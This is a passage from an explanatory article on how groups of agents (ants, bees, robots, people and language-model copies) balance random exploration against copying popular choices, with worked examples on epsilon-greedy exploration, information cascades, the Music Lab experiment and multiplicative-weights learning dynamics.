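Randomness can also stop the agents in a group from all starting in the same place. In He and colleagues' grid search, some groups consisted of 16 copies of a language model. With no instruction about where to begin, the copies chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so a group of 16 usually learned no more from its first moves than one agent could have. Adding a sentence telling them to pick their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, more than three times as much as changing the network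 through which they shared results. Agents that used a statistical model to decide where exploring was worthwhile did better still.

Some groups need less randomness, though. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that language models kept switching too much in a task where members had to adjust to one another using only feedback about the group. Training them to switch less often was one way to bring their behavior closer to that of human groups.

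### Ants that leave the trail

Ants that find food leave a chemical trail, which other ants follow and reinforce. This lets a colony concentrate on a food source quickly, but according to the review *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, many species fail to switch to a better source once most of their foragers are collecting from a poorer one.

Deneubourg and colleagues proposed that an ant colony can gather more food if its ants follow trails imperfectly than if they never stray, and called this a strategy of errors. An ant that loses the trail isn't collecting the known food, but it may find food that no other ant has found. Nishimori and Nishimura (2014), in *アリの集団採餌とエラー戦略* ("Collective foraging in ants and the strategy of errors"), extended the model and found cases in which a colony foraged best when its ants differed in how much they erred. Such a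 colony is a mixed population in the strict sense, because some ants explore more than others.

*The role of noise in self-organized decision making* attributes the benefit of noise to general mathematical properties of groups that organise themselves through feedback, so the argument isn't specific to ants. It uses a model of slime mould to show that noise can help the mould choose well as risks change over time. Noise can also help with physical traps. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* reports that imprecise trail-following helps a group of ants leave a poor route, and that this still works over a long series of connected decisions.

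It is less clear that real ants make errors because the errors help the colony. *Automated tracking and analysis of ant trajectories shows variation in forager exploration* found that some ants wander as they cross a trail and cover ground that others miss. This might help the colony find food, but it might also expose those ants to danger. *Comparative Quantification of Trail-Following Behavior in Pest Ants* compared six pest species and found that the two "crazy ant" species ran two to three times as fast as the others and followed trails less accurately, yet all six completed trails about equally well. The differences may therefore come from the ants' bodies more than from an evolved strategy.

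Colonies can also stay flexible without errors. A trail that evaporates quickly stops attracting ants soon after the food runs out. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) showed that crowding at a feeder can also send foragers elsewhere.

### How much randomness is enough

The right amount of random choice depends largely on how often the best option changes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) calls the average time between such changes the effective horizon. Changes that leave the same option best matter much less. In one of its examples, a website with k news articles replaces one of them every τ/k periods. Each new article has only a 1/k chance of being the best, so the best choice changes about once every τ periods.

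The cost of a bad choice matters as well, and a rough calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose the best of K options changes every τ rounds, and an epsilon-greedy agent needs n random tries of the new best option to notice. Each random pick lands on that option with probability 1/K, so noticing takes about K·n/ε rounds. Let c be the average loss from a random pick, and Δ the loss from a round spent on the outdated option. The average loss per round is then about

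ε·c + (1 − ε) · Δ · K·n / (ε·τ).

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when

ε = √(K·n·Δ / (c·τ)).

The agent should explore a tenth as often if changes are a hundred times rarer, and half as often if random picks lose four times as much.

In the running example, c is 0.15 and Δ is 0.3. If the options keep swapping every 50 rounds and three tries are enough to notice, the best ε is about 0.49. An agent on its own would have to choose at random in half its rounds, and would earn only about 0.59, not much more than the 0.55 from choosing at random all the time. With a swap every 5,000 rounds, the best ε falls to about 0.05 and the payoff rises to about 0.69. A hundred agents who share their results can reach that same payoff with swaps every 50 rounds, because together they make a hundred times as many random picks. (The calculation ignores false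 alarms, which would lower all these figures somewhat.)

In practice an agent rarely knows τ. *Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds* (2017) describes Ada-Greedy, a version of epsilon-greedy that tests in every round whether the payoffs have changed and starts over if they seem to have. It still needs a setting that balances slow detection of changes against extra losses when nothing changes, and choosing that setting well takes some prior knowledge of the environment.

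The cost c can also vary between agents in a group. In the colouring experiment, a random choice mainly harmed the bot's neighbours, who had to deal with the new clash. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled whole networks when placed at the centre, but at the edge, where they had few neighbours, the number of clashes hardly depended on how often they chose at random.

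## Copying what is popular

On its own, an agent can repeat the option that has given the best rewards or choose at random, but it needs other agents to copy what is popular. It never sees what rewards anyone got from the popular option, so how well it does depends entirely on what the agents it copies know.

### The conformity exponent

The copying formula for two options extends to any number of them. If s_i is the popularity share of option i, a copying agent picks that option with probability

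P(i) = s_i^θ / (s_1^θ + s_2^θ + … + s_K^θ).

As with two options, θ = 0 means choosing at random and θ = 1 means copying in proportion to popularity. Between 0 and 1, the agent favours the popular option, but less strongly than proportional copying would. At θ = 0.5, for example, an option with a 70% share is chosen with a probability of only 60%. A negative θ makes the agent avoid popular options.

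With two options, the formula raises the odds to the power θ, so a lead grows when θ is above 1. Suppose 55 of the 100 agents are on A and all 100 copy with θ = 2. The odds start at 55 to 45 and are squared in every round. Apart from chance variation, A's share rises from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8% over five rounds. If the 55 had been on B, B's share would have grown in the same way.

### Drift

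The formula doesn't include payoffs, so a population made up only of copiers can't learn. Proportional copying (θ = 1) is the clearest example. Suppose all 100 agents choose at random in the first round and then copy in proportion to popularity for the rest of the game. If 50 choose A, the number choosing A in the next round will be 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If that number turns out to be 54, the average for the following round will be 54, because nothing pulls the number back to 50 or towards the better option.

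The share wanders like this until everyone happens to be on the same option. Then it stops for good, since nobody is left on the other option to copy. From an even start this takes about 140 rounds on average. The probability that A wins is equal to its starting share, so 50% here, and it would be 50% even if A paid ten times as much as B. (Geneticists call the same process genetic drift, when a gene variant with no effect on survival spreads or disappears by luck.)

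The expected payoff is 0.55 per round throughout, the same as for random choice. A higher θ makes the group settle sooner but doesn't change that average. The group settles on the better option half the time.

### Copying agents that have learned

Copying becomes valuable once the other agents have learned something about the options. Suppose each of the 100 agents has tried both options once and settled on the one that paid more, which gives each a 0.65 chance of being on A. A newcomer then joins the majority. If the 100 learned separately, the majority is on A about 99.9% of the time, so the newcomer can expect 0.70 per round, while the 100 agents average 0.595.

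The newcomer does better than its teachers because their mistakes were independent, so more than half of a large group will rarely make the same mistake, though this happens quite often in a small group. The majority is right 94% of the time with 25 agents but only 72% with three, which lowers the copier's payoff to 0.615. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, uses the same arithmetic.

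How much of this a copier gets depends on θ. The table shows the typical case in which 65 of the settled agents are on A, assuming they stay where they are when A and B swap payoffs.

| Copier's rule | Chance of picking A | Payoff before the swap | Payoff after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| θ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.595 | 0.505 |
| θ = 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| θ = 5 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
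| Always the majority | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A proportional copier in effect picks one agent at random and does what it does, so it performs exactly as well as the average agent. Only a copier with θ above 1 benefits from the size of the group. Its stronger tendency to follow the majority hurts it most after the swap, when a pure majority copier earns 0.40 per round until most of the others have moved. A copier that also checked its own payoffs could notice the drop, but imitate-the-popular does not check them.

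The calculation also assumes that the newcomer counts only agents that learned for themselves. If 100 newcomers have already joined the majority, the next one sees 165 agents on A and 35 on B. This larger majority provides the same evidence as the original 65 to 35, because copiers add no learning of their own.

### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) argue in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that when everybody sees earlier choices before making their own, even perfectly rational people may soon stop using their own information. They note that Banerjee independently developed a model of this kind of herding.

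In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. It is worth 1 or 0, with equal probability, and adopting it costs ½. Each person gets a private hint, good or bad, which is correct with probability p. Everyone sees the earlier people's choices but not their hints. Anyone who finds the two choices equally attractive tosses a coin.

The first person follows their hint, so everyone can infer the hint from the choice. Suppose the first person adopts. The second adopts too if their own hint is good, and tosses a coin if it is bad, because the two hints cancel out. Now suppose both have adopted and the third person has a bad hint. It cancels the first person's good one, leaving the second person's choice, which is more likely to have come from a good hint than from a bad hint and a coin toss. So the third person adopts whether their own hint is good or bad. The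 fourth person therefore learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone who follows. This is an information cascade, in which people ignore their own information and are right to do so given what they can see.

If the first two people choose differently, the third starts afresh. That has a probability of only p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. The probability that a cascade ends up on the right choice is

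p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

With p = 0.65 this comes to 69%. So 100 people who choose in turn, each with a hint that is right 65% of the time, do little better as a crowd than any one of them would alone, because nearly all the hints they hold stop affecting what anyone chooses. If all 100 had chosen separately, the majority would have been right 99.9% of the time.

A cascade is easy to break. With p = 0.65, somebody who joins an adopting cascade despite a bad hint gives adoption only a 55% chance of being right. One public hint of the same quality against adoption lowers this to 40%, and the next person will go by their own hint again. This holds whether three people or three thousand have joined, because everybody knows the later ones added no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that rests on punishing deviants, a taste for fitting in, or a real benefit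 from doing what others do, such as driving on the same side of the road. Those kinds of conformity get harder to dislodge as they spread.

Agents that follow the copying formula are worse off than the people in this model because they only count how many agents are on each option. If 99 agents are on A and one is on B, a copier with θ = 2 chooses B about once in 10,000 choices, however little evidence the 99 had to begin with. A herd of simple copiers can therefore be as poorly informed as a cascade but less fragile.

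Cascades don't always form when people watch each other. In the model, people see earlier choices but not the hints behind them or their results. If they could see the hints too, a long enough run of contrary hints would eventually change their choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of later theory, including cases where watching others pools information efficiently and cases where it blocks learning completely.

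### Popularity as a record of past results

Popularity can also be useful as a substitute for memory. Ellison and Fudenberg studied this in 1993 with agents who see how two technologies did in the latest period but keep no older records. Imagine farmers choosing between two crops, where the weather affects everyone's harvest at once. If all of them planted whatever did better last year, one freak season could send them to the wrong crop. Under popularity weighting, a farmer on crop A switches to B only if

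B's payoff last year − A's payoff last year > m × (A's share − B's share),

where m is the weight given to popularity. With 80% of farmers on A and m = 0.5, B has to win by more than 0.3. This makes sense if A became popular by doing better in most earlier years, since its share then sums up seasons that no individual farmer remembers. If m is too large, no single season can ever outweigh the lead, and the farmers are stuck with whichever crop got ahead first.

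Popularity can influence agents' choices even when no agent pays attention to it. Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016), in *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, describe an "implicit popularity weighting" in populations where each agent compares its payoff with that of one other agent picked at random. Good options attract users, so agents meet those users more often and have more chances to switch.

### The Music Lab

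In real markets it's hard to tell whether a hit was the best product or was just lucky early on, because we see each market play out only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of the same market. They built a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

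The website randomly assigned visitors either to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs, or to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. The songs appeared in random order the first time, but the second time the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

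A song's market share in the independent group was the measure of its quality. Downloads were more unequal in all 16 worlds than in the matching independent group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that sorting the list made copying much stronger. The Gini coefficient below measures inequality from 0 (all songs equally successful) to 1.

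| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance for a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Unpredictability also rose by about half, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The comparison between the two columns is much weaker evidence than the comparison within each experiment, where visitors were randomly assigned to see the counts or not. The two experiments recruited visitors from different parts of the website, and 36% were female in the first against 74% in the second. Sorting also put popular songs at the top of the page, where people might click on them regardless of the counts.

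Salganik and Watts point out a paradox. Download counts give each visitor useful information, but the more visitors use it, the less anyone can learn about the songs from the final counts. The newcomer who counted 165 agents on A had the same problem.

A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, produced similar inequality but apparently less unpredictability. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because people in its two worlds played 7.2 songs each on average, against 3.5 in the second experiment, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. If so, people who try more options for themselves can copy each other with less risk of missing good ones.

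False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters reversed the true popularity ranking of the songs, and 12,207 people then used the site. Most songs later gained the popularity that the false ranking had shown.

### Groups of people facing a change

An online experiment with 699 people is much closer to the running example than the Music Lab, which had no payoffs and songs that never changed. Participants chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds. Of these people, 126 played alone and 573 played in groups of up to 27. Group members saw how many of the others had chosen each machine in the previous round, but not what those choices had paid. For the first 40 rounds, one machine was good and two were poor. Then, without announcement, one of the poor machines became better than the good one.

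Nobody's payoff fell when this happened, because the old favourite was as good as before. Only someone who tried the improved machine could find out about it. In the running example, agents on A begin to fail more often after the swap, which gives them a sign of the change.

The experimenters made the task easy, moderate or hard by changing the gap between the machines' average payoffs (1.26, 0.74 or 0.3 cents) while keeping the same kind of noise. After the change, larger groups did better than smaller ones in the easy task but worse in the moderate task, where more of their members stayed on the outdated machine. Groups in the moderate task had beaten lone players from about round 9 to round 40, but fell behind them for a few rounds after the change. Larger groups also did worse after the change in the hard task, but the difference was too small to see in a graph.

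To explain this, the experimenters fitted a model to each person's choices:

chance of an option = σ × (copying formula) + (1 − σ) × (own learning).

Here σ is the weight a person gives to others' choices, and own learning means favouring choices that have rewarded that person well. The average θ was 1.65 in the easy task, 3.00 in the moderate one and 2.67 in the hard one, so people conformed more strongly when it was harder to judge the machines for themselves. They also gave others' choices more weight in larger groups. Simulated groups built from the fitted values behaved similarly. After the change, large groups beat small ones in 59.5% of runs of the easy task, while small groups beat large ones in 69.5% of runs of the moderate task.

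In further simulations with σ = 0.3 and θ = 1, groups of 30 recovered from the change as quickly as groups of three. With σ = 0.9 and θ = 3, large groups settled on a good or a poor machine almost at random and stayed with it. Groups of three were less prone to this because two people who happen to explore in the same round can form a new majority, whereas a group of ten would need six. The real participants mostly avoided getting stuck this way because they copied only moderately, with σ averaging about 0.3.

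The 573 people in groups also differed greatly in how they responded to others' choices. Based on the fitted θ, 401 (70%) were conformists, who favoured popular machines, 37 (6%) were anti-conformists, who avoided them, and 135 (24%) responded to others almost at random. Most of the anti-conformists were in the hard task, where they tried unpopular machines fairly often. This variety probably made herding less likely but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

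Human groups are therefore already mixed, but the labels describe participants only roughly. The "random" participants still learned from their own payoffs, and relied on them increasingly as the game went on. Some may have been weak conformists, because the method couldn't reliably detect a θ between 0 and 1. When the experimenters tested it on simulated players whose true θ they knew, it wrongly labelled 18.5% of these players as random. Every participant also combined copying with learning to some degree, whereas the agents in the running example each follow a single rule.

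### When popularity misleads a minority

The assumption so far, that one option is best for everybody, can easily fail. In the Music Lab's second experiment, the acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older listeners. Teenagers' download counts would have been a poor guide for those listeners.

In the running example, suppose that A is better for only 70 of the 100 agents and that the payoffs are reversed for the other 30. Each agent still has a 0.65 chance of settling on the option that suits it. On average, 56 agents are then on A instead of 65, and the majority is on A only about 89% of the time. Newcomers who join the majority earn 0.67 on average if they belong to the larger type and 0.43 if they belong to the smaller one, compared with 0.595 for either type when learning alone. If 70% of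 newcomers are of the larger type, the average across all newcomers is 0.597, because the smaller type's losses almost cancel the larger type's gains.

Agents that see payoffs can still settle on the wrong option. Hedlund and Oyarzun model a population with two types of agent, each suited to a different option. Each agent compares its latest payoff with that of one other agent, and also gets an unbiased signal of how differently the other's option would work for itself. For example, a remote farmer who sees a neighbour's good harvest from hybrid maize may know roughly how much more it would cost to bring in the seed. Each comparison favours the right option on average, but the population always ends up in an inefficient state. Either everyone adopts the option that suits one type, or some agents of each type keep using the wrong option.

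Which of these happens depends on how large each type is and how much it gains from its own best option. If both types gain 0.3, and agents respond to payoffs as strongly as the model allows, everyone ends up on the larger type's option once that type makes up more than 57.5% of the population. Up to 42% of agents can therefore end up using an option that doesn't suit them. This happens because a single comparison leads an agent to the better option only 57.5% of the time, and members of the minority keep meeting agents who use the majority's option.

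When agents of one type observe their own type more often, more of them end up on the option that suits them, but fewer agents of the other type end up on theirs. Ellison and Fudenberg similarly found that when agents see only their neighbours, most of whom have the same best option, a larger fraction of the population chooses well in the long run if each agent looks at a smaller neighbourhood. But when everyone has the same best option, as in the calculation with 100 settled agents, a copier gains from looking at as many others as possible.

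## How the rules together make a group learn

A newcomer who copies a settled majority benefits from what the others have already learned. When everyone copies, nobody has learned about the options independently, so the group needs another source of information. One simple source is for each agent to look at what another agent chose and check how that option has just performed before copying it. If agents also choose at random occasionally, they can find the better option together, and find it again after a change, without remembering anything.

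### Consider, then check

Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017), in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, analysed a model that works this way. It has N agents and m options, and in every round each agent takes two steps:

1. **Consider an option.** With probability μ, the agent considers one of the m options at random. Otherwise it considers an option in proportion to its popularity, which only requires seeing what one randomly chosen agent did in the last round.
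2. **Check it.** The agent looks at the option's latest signal, which is either good or bad. It adopts the option with probability β after a good signal and with a lower probability, α, after a bad one. An agent that doesn't adopt the option sits out the round.

The popularity shares for the next round count only the agents that adopted something.

Suppose 50 of 100 agents are on A and 50 on B, with β = 0.7, α = 0.3 and no random picks. This round, A's signal is good and B's is bad. About 50 agents consider A, and 35 of them adopt it. Another 50 consider B, and 15 adopt it. A's share rises from 50% to 70%. If the signals are the same next round, 70 agents consider A and 49 adopt it, while 30 consider B and 9 adopt it, which raises A's share to 84%.

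The exploration rate μ adds random choice, and the draw by popularity is imitate-the-popular with θ = 1. The check takes the place of repeat-the-best, but it is a much weaker rule because the agent uses one recent result and keeps no average. This makes it closer to win-stay lose-shift.

Neither step works well without the other. If agents adopt whatever they consider, popularity drifts as it does in any group of pure copiers. If they always consider options at random (μ = 1), they carry nothing over from one round to the next. Celis and colleagues support a simple version of the model with observational data on amateur investors who could copy one another on an online platform.

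### Popularity as the group's memory

No agent in this model remembers anything, yet A's share of 84% reflects two rounds of signals. If the group starts evenly split, makes no random picks and is very large, then after any number of rounds

A's share / B's share = (β/α)^(A's good signals − B's good signals).

The shares therefore act as a running count of all the signals so far, although no agent has counted them. An agent that copies a randomly chosen member of the group uses information from all those signals.

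Computer scientists know this procedure as the multiplicative weights update method. In its usual form, a single decision maker keeps a weight W for each option and chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it updates each weight:

new W = [(1 − μ) × old W + μ × average weight] × (β after a good signal, α after a bad one).

The number of agents choosing an option corresponds to the option's weight in the algorithm. Celis and colleagues proved that an infinitely large group reproduces this algorithm exactly, and that a finite group approximates it.

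The algorithm needs a signal from every option in every round. Each agent in a bandit problem sees only one result at a time, so it can't get all these signals alone. In a large group, some members look at each option, so the group as a whole sees every result and faces an easier problem than any one agent.

### What the regret bound promises

Celis and colleagues set α = 1 − β and measure how strongly agents react to signals by

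δ = ln(β / (1 − β)).

This is 0 when β = 0.5, meaning that agents ignore the signal, and it rises with β. For an infinitely large group, they proved that the average regret per round over T rounds is at most

ln m / (δT) + δ + 6μ/δ.

The first term is the loss from starting without knowledge, which shrinks over the rounds. The second is the loss from overreacting to chance signals, and the third is the loss from random picks. If β is at most about 0.73, T is at least ln m / δ² and μ is at most δ²/6, then each term is at most δ, so the total is at most 3δ.

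The proof compares a lower and an upper bound on the total weight. The total is at least the weight of the best option, which grows with that option's good signals. The good signals that the group collects limit how fast the total can grow. The group's results therefore can't fall far behind those of the best option.

For a finite group, the bound rises to 6δ, and the group must be very large. Chance makes a finite group drift from the infinite one, and the bound on this gap can grow fivefold in every round. Celis and colleagues therefore divide time into stretches and restart the comparison in each. This works only if every option still has some agents at the start of each stretch. That requires μ to be greater than zero, because without random picks, an option that loses all its agents by chance can't regain any.

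The bound is too loose to be useful for groups of realistic size. In the running example, the average payoffs of A and B differ by 0.3, so the average regret can't exceed 0.3 however badly the agents choose. With β = 0.7, the finite-group bound is about 5. Bringing it below 0.3 would require β below 0.513 and, by the paper's rough condition on group size, m^(1/δ²), more than 2^400 agents, a number with 121 digits. The theorem shows that such groups can learn in principle, but finding out how well a particular group does requires calculation or simulation.

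Lazarsfeld and Alistarh (2023), in *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning*, obtained much stronger guarantees for a related rule without random choice. Each agent looks at one other agent and switches to its option with a probability proportional to that option's latest payoff. Otherwise it keeps its current option. If the average payoffs never change, then with high probability everyone in a large group of n agents is on the best option after roughly √n rounds. The average agent's total regret then stops growing.

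The same rule has weak guarantees when payoffs change. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh could show low regret only for very short runs, about six rounds for a billion agents. They also proved that in runs longer than roughly √n rounds, some sequences of changing payoffs make regret grow in proportion to time.

### How much randomness the mix needs

The running example shows what random picks cost and what they buy. Let each agent see its own signal, drawn independently, instead of one signal that everyone shares. With β = 0.7 and α = 0.3, an agent that considers A adopts it with probability

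0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

and one that considers B adopts it with probability

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

In a large population without random picks, each round therefore multiplies the odds of A by 0.58/0.46, or about 1.26. From an even start, A's share reaches 56% after one round and 91% after ten. After 50 rounds, only about one agent in 100,000 is still on B, so a group of 100 has almost certainly lost B. If A and B then swap payoffs, a group that has lost B stays on A for good. An infinite population would still have some agents on B, but it would need another 50 rounds to return to an even split, because B recovers at the same rate it declined.

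The table compares this with three levels of random choice. The figures are for a large population, except that the row for μ = 0 assumes a group of 100 that has lost B by the time of the swap.

| μ | Share on A before the swap | Payoff before the swap | Rounds until most agents are on B | Average payoff over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 0.70 | never | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 0.67 | 8 | 0.64 |
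| 0.2 | 74% | 0.62 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |

The first few random picks are worth far more than later ones. Going from μ = 0 to μ = 0.05 lowers the payoff before the swap by 0.03 and saves the group from being stuck on A forever. Going on to μ = 0.2 costs another 0.05 and brings the change of majority forward by only five rounds. (A new majority isn't a full recovery, though. With μ = 0.05, it takes about 20 rounds for 88% of agents to be on B.)

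Over the whole game, the mix with μ = 0.05 earns 0.64 per round. Choosing by coin toss earns 0.55, a lone agent using win-stay lose-shift earns about 0.60, and a perfect chooser would earn 0.70. These payoffs are averages over the agents in play, and with μ = 0.05 about 43% of agents sit out each round. If all agents kept considering options until they adopted one, the shares would be the same and everyone would be in play, but each agent would need nearly two signals per round.

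A group of 100 can also rely on random picks to bring B back soon after it disappears. With μ = 0.05, an average of 2.5 agents per round consider B because of a random pick, and the chance that none do is only 8%.

Agents could also react more strongly to their signals. If they always adopt after a good signal and never after a bad one (β = 1, α = 0), each round multiplies the odds of A by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. With μ = 0.05, 97% of agents settle on A before the swap, and most are on B within five rounds after it, so the group does better in both periods.

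The regret bound favours weak reactions because, in the model that Celis and colleagues analysed, everyone who considers an option in a given round sees the same signal. If A's signal is bad and B's is good, which has a probability of 12% in any round before the swap, no agent with β = 1 and α = 0 adopts A, and A's share drops to zero at once. With private signals, good and bad luck largely cancel out across a big population, so strong reactions do little harm.

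### Bees and the single learner

Honeybees looking for a new nest site use a different kind of check. A scout that has visited a site returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance to show other bees where it is. The scout dances longer for a better site. In the *weighted voter model*, a simplified account of this behaviour, each bee goes to the site advertised by the first dance it meets, without comparing sites or needing to know how good that one is.

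This is still copying by popularity, but the dances have already weighted the popularity by quality. If n_A bees are on site A, with average quality q_A, and n_B are on site B, with average quality q_B, a bee chooses A with probability

n_A · q_A / (n_A · q_A + n_B · q_B).

With the average payoffs of the running example and starting from an even split, A's share rises to 64%, 75%, 84% and 90% over four rounds. Agents with β = 1, α = 0 and no random picks would produce the same shares.

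Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proved that a very large swarm following this model changes its shares exactly as one reinforcement learner would change its choice probabilities on average. A reinforcement learner is an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. This one uses a variant of Cross learning, an old rule named after the economist John Cross. Under Cross learning, a learner that chooses option k and receives a payoff r raises the probability of k by r × (1 − p_k), where p_k is its current probability, and lowers the other probabilities to make room. The variant, which Soma and colleagues call Maynard-Cross learning, divides r by the learner's current average payoff v:

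new p_k = p_k + (r/v) × (1 − p_k).

Each bee contributes one such update, divided by the number of bees. With 100 bees split evenly between A and B, and v = 0.55, the bees on A have 35 successes on average and those on B have 20. Each success on A raises A's share by 1/100 × 1/0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.9 percentage points, and each success on B lowers it by the same amount. The 15 extra successes on A therefore raise its share by about 14 points, from 50% to the 64% above.

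Here, a crowd of simple agents and a single clever one carry out the same algorithm, but the crowd has the advantage of taking 100 samples for every step. In simulations by Soma and colleagues, a swarm of copiers agreed on an option much faster than bees that each used the learning rule alone.

A swarm can be equivalent to a reinforcement learner without being a particularly good one. Soma and colleagues tried three variants in which agents considered payoffs when deciding whether to copy, and the swarm found the best option faster in all three. They also note that more advanced bandit algorithms exist. The bees' rule may still suit bees, since it needs very little communication and no comparison of numbers.

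The proof assumes an infinitely large population of identical agents that mix freely. To test smaller swarms, Soma and colleagues simulated a choice among ten sites 1,000 times for each swarm size. Swarms of 500 scouts found the best site and closely followed the theory, but swarms with too few scouts often settled on a worse one. A real swarm of 10,000 bees sends out roughly 200 to 500 scouts. Each scout needed to encounter the dances of only about five others for the theory to hold well. But the simulation settings were largely arbitrary, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

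The model also leaves out much of what real bees do. They use stop signals to interrupt one another's dances, and the search ends once enough bees agree on a site. Some bees commit to a site without following a dance, which Soma and colleagues compare to the random picks of an epsilon-greedy agent. The weighted voter model has no such picks, so a swarm that follows it can't return to a site that every bee has left.

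### Mixed agents or a mixed population

A group of 100 can reach μ = 0.05 with five agents who always choose at random or with 100 who each do so 5% of the time. In the model of Celis and colleagues, the two groups behave the same on average. If A's popularity share is q, the expected number of agents considering A is 95q + 2.5 in both groups.

Five fixed explorers always make five random picks per round, while the number varies if 100 agents each explore 5% of the time. The chance that no random pick lands on B in a given round is 3% with the fixed explorers and 8% with the occasional ones. Fixed explorers therefore give a small group a steadier supply of information. But a group of ten would need half an explorer to average 5% exploration, so its members would each have to explore 5% of the time instead. A group that relies on a few fixed explorers also stops exploring altogether if they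 fail or leave.

Fixed explorers also earn less than the others: about 0.57 per round in play before the swap, against 0.68.

Agents in this model have no memory, but memory would make a further difference. By round 50, a fixed explorer has considered B about 25 times, enough to estimate its success rate to within about 0.1. An agent that explores in 5% of rounds has considered B at random only once or twice. If agents kept records but couldn't share them, the fixed explorers could notice much more easily that B had improved.

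Prasetyo, De Masi and Ferrante (2019), in *Collective decision making in dynamic environments*, tested both kinds of mix in simulated robot swarms. The robots used the weighted voter model to choose between two sites, which swapped quality partway through. In one version, some robots were stubborn and never changed their choice. In the other, every robot had a small probability of switching at random after copying another.

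Both methods let the swarm follow the change. A few stubborn robots were enough, and adding more made performance worse in large swarms when the sites were hard to tell apart. A higher probability of random switching made the swarm adapt faster but choose less accurately. Larger swarms adapted better because of their size, not crowding, since robot density had no effect unless it was very low.

A stubborn robot keeps only its own option in use, whereas a single random chooser eventually reaches every option. With two options, one stubborn robot on each is enough to keep both in use, but with 50 options a swarm would need 50 stubborn robots. But *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) shows that stubborn agents, corrupted messages and independent discovery all enter the equations for a swarm's average behaviour as equivalent terms. So an observer who saw only the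 average share of robots on each option might not be able to tell a swarm with a few stubborn members from one in which every robot makes occasional errors.

### Rules that don't average out

In the running example, combining rules that each favour the better option is fairly safe. If two rules each move agents towards A, so does any mixture of them. This reasoning can fail when payoffs depend on what other agents choose and there are more than two options.

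*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) uses a five-action game to show how. Both learning rules are forms of payoff-based imitation, in which an agent looks at one other agent's action and decides whether to copy it. Under the *imitate-the-best* rule, it copies the action only if no other action currently has a higher payoff. Under the *proportional* rule, it copies with a probability that rises steadily with the action's payoff.

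Action 5 is terrible, and action 1 has a high payoff only while others are playing action 5. Actions 2, 3 and 4 are each an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone plays that action, nobody gains by switching. Action 2 has a high payoff if hardly anyone plays 3 or 4, and a very low one otherwise.

At first, action 1 pays best under either rule, but it stops paying once agents abandon action 5. What happens next depends on how many agents are still playing actions 3 and 4:

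- **Everyone imitates the best.** Agents leave actions 3, 4 and 5 at the same rate for action 1. By the time action 1 stops paying, actions 3 and 4 are too rare to spoil action 2, which takes over.
- **Everyone uses the proportional rule.** Action 5 is so bad that actions 3 and 4 look good beside it and spread from the start. This keeps action 2 down. Action 3 then wins because it gains more from its own popularity than action 4 does.
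- **Agents mix the two rules.** Actions 3 and 4 become less common, but slowly enough to keep action 2 unattractive. Action 4 pays slightly more than action 3 while many agents are on action 1, and this advantage lets it win.

As the payoffs in the game become more extreme, these outcomes follow from almost any starting point. The mixture leads to action 4 whether agents use the proportional rule 1% or 99% of the time.

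The mixture also leads to the worst of the three equilibria in this game, since everyone would earn more if they all played action 2 or 3. But one can adjust the payoffs so that a different equilibrium has the highest payoff without changing how the agents behave, so this result isn't a general argument against mixing. Golman chose this game to separate the rules, so it doesn't show how often such surprises occur. In the main version, each agent sometimes uses one rule and sometimes the other, but Golman reports that a population in which each agent always uses the same rule behaves similarly in at least some games.

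### When mixed populations settle

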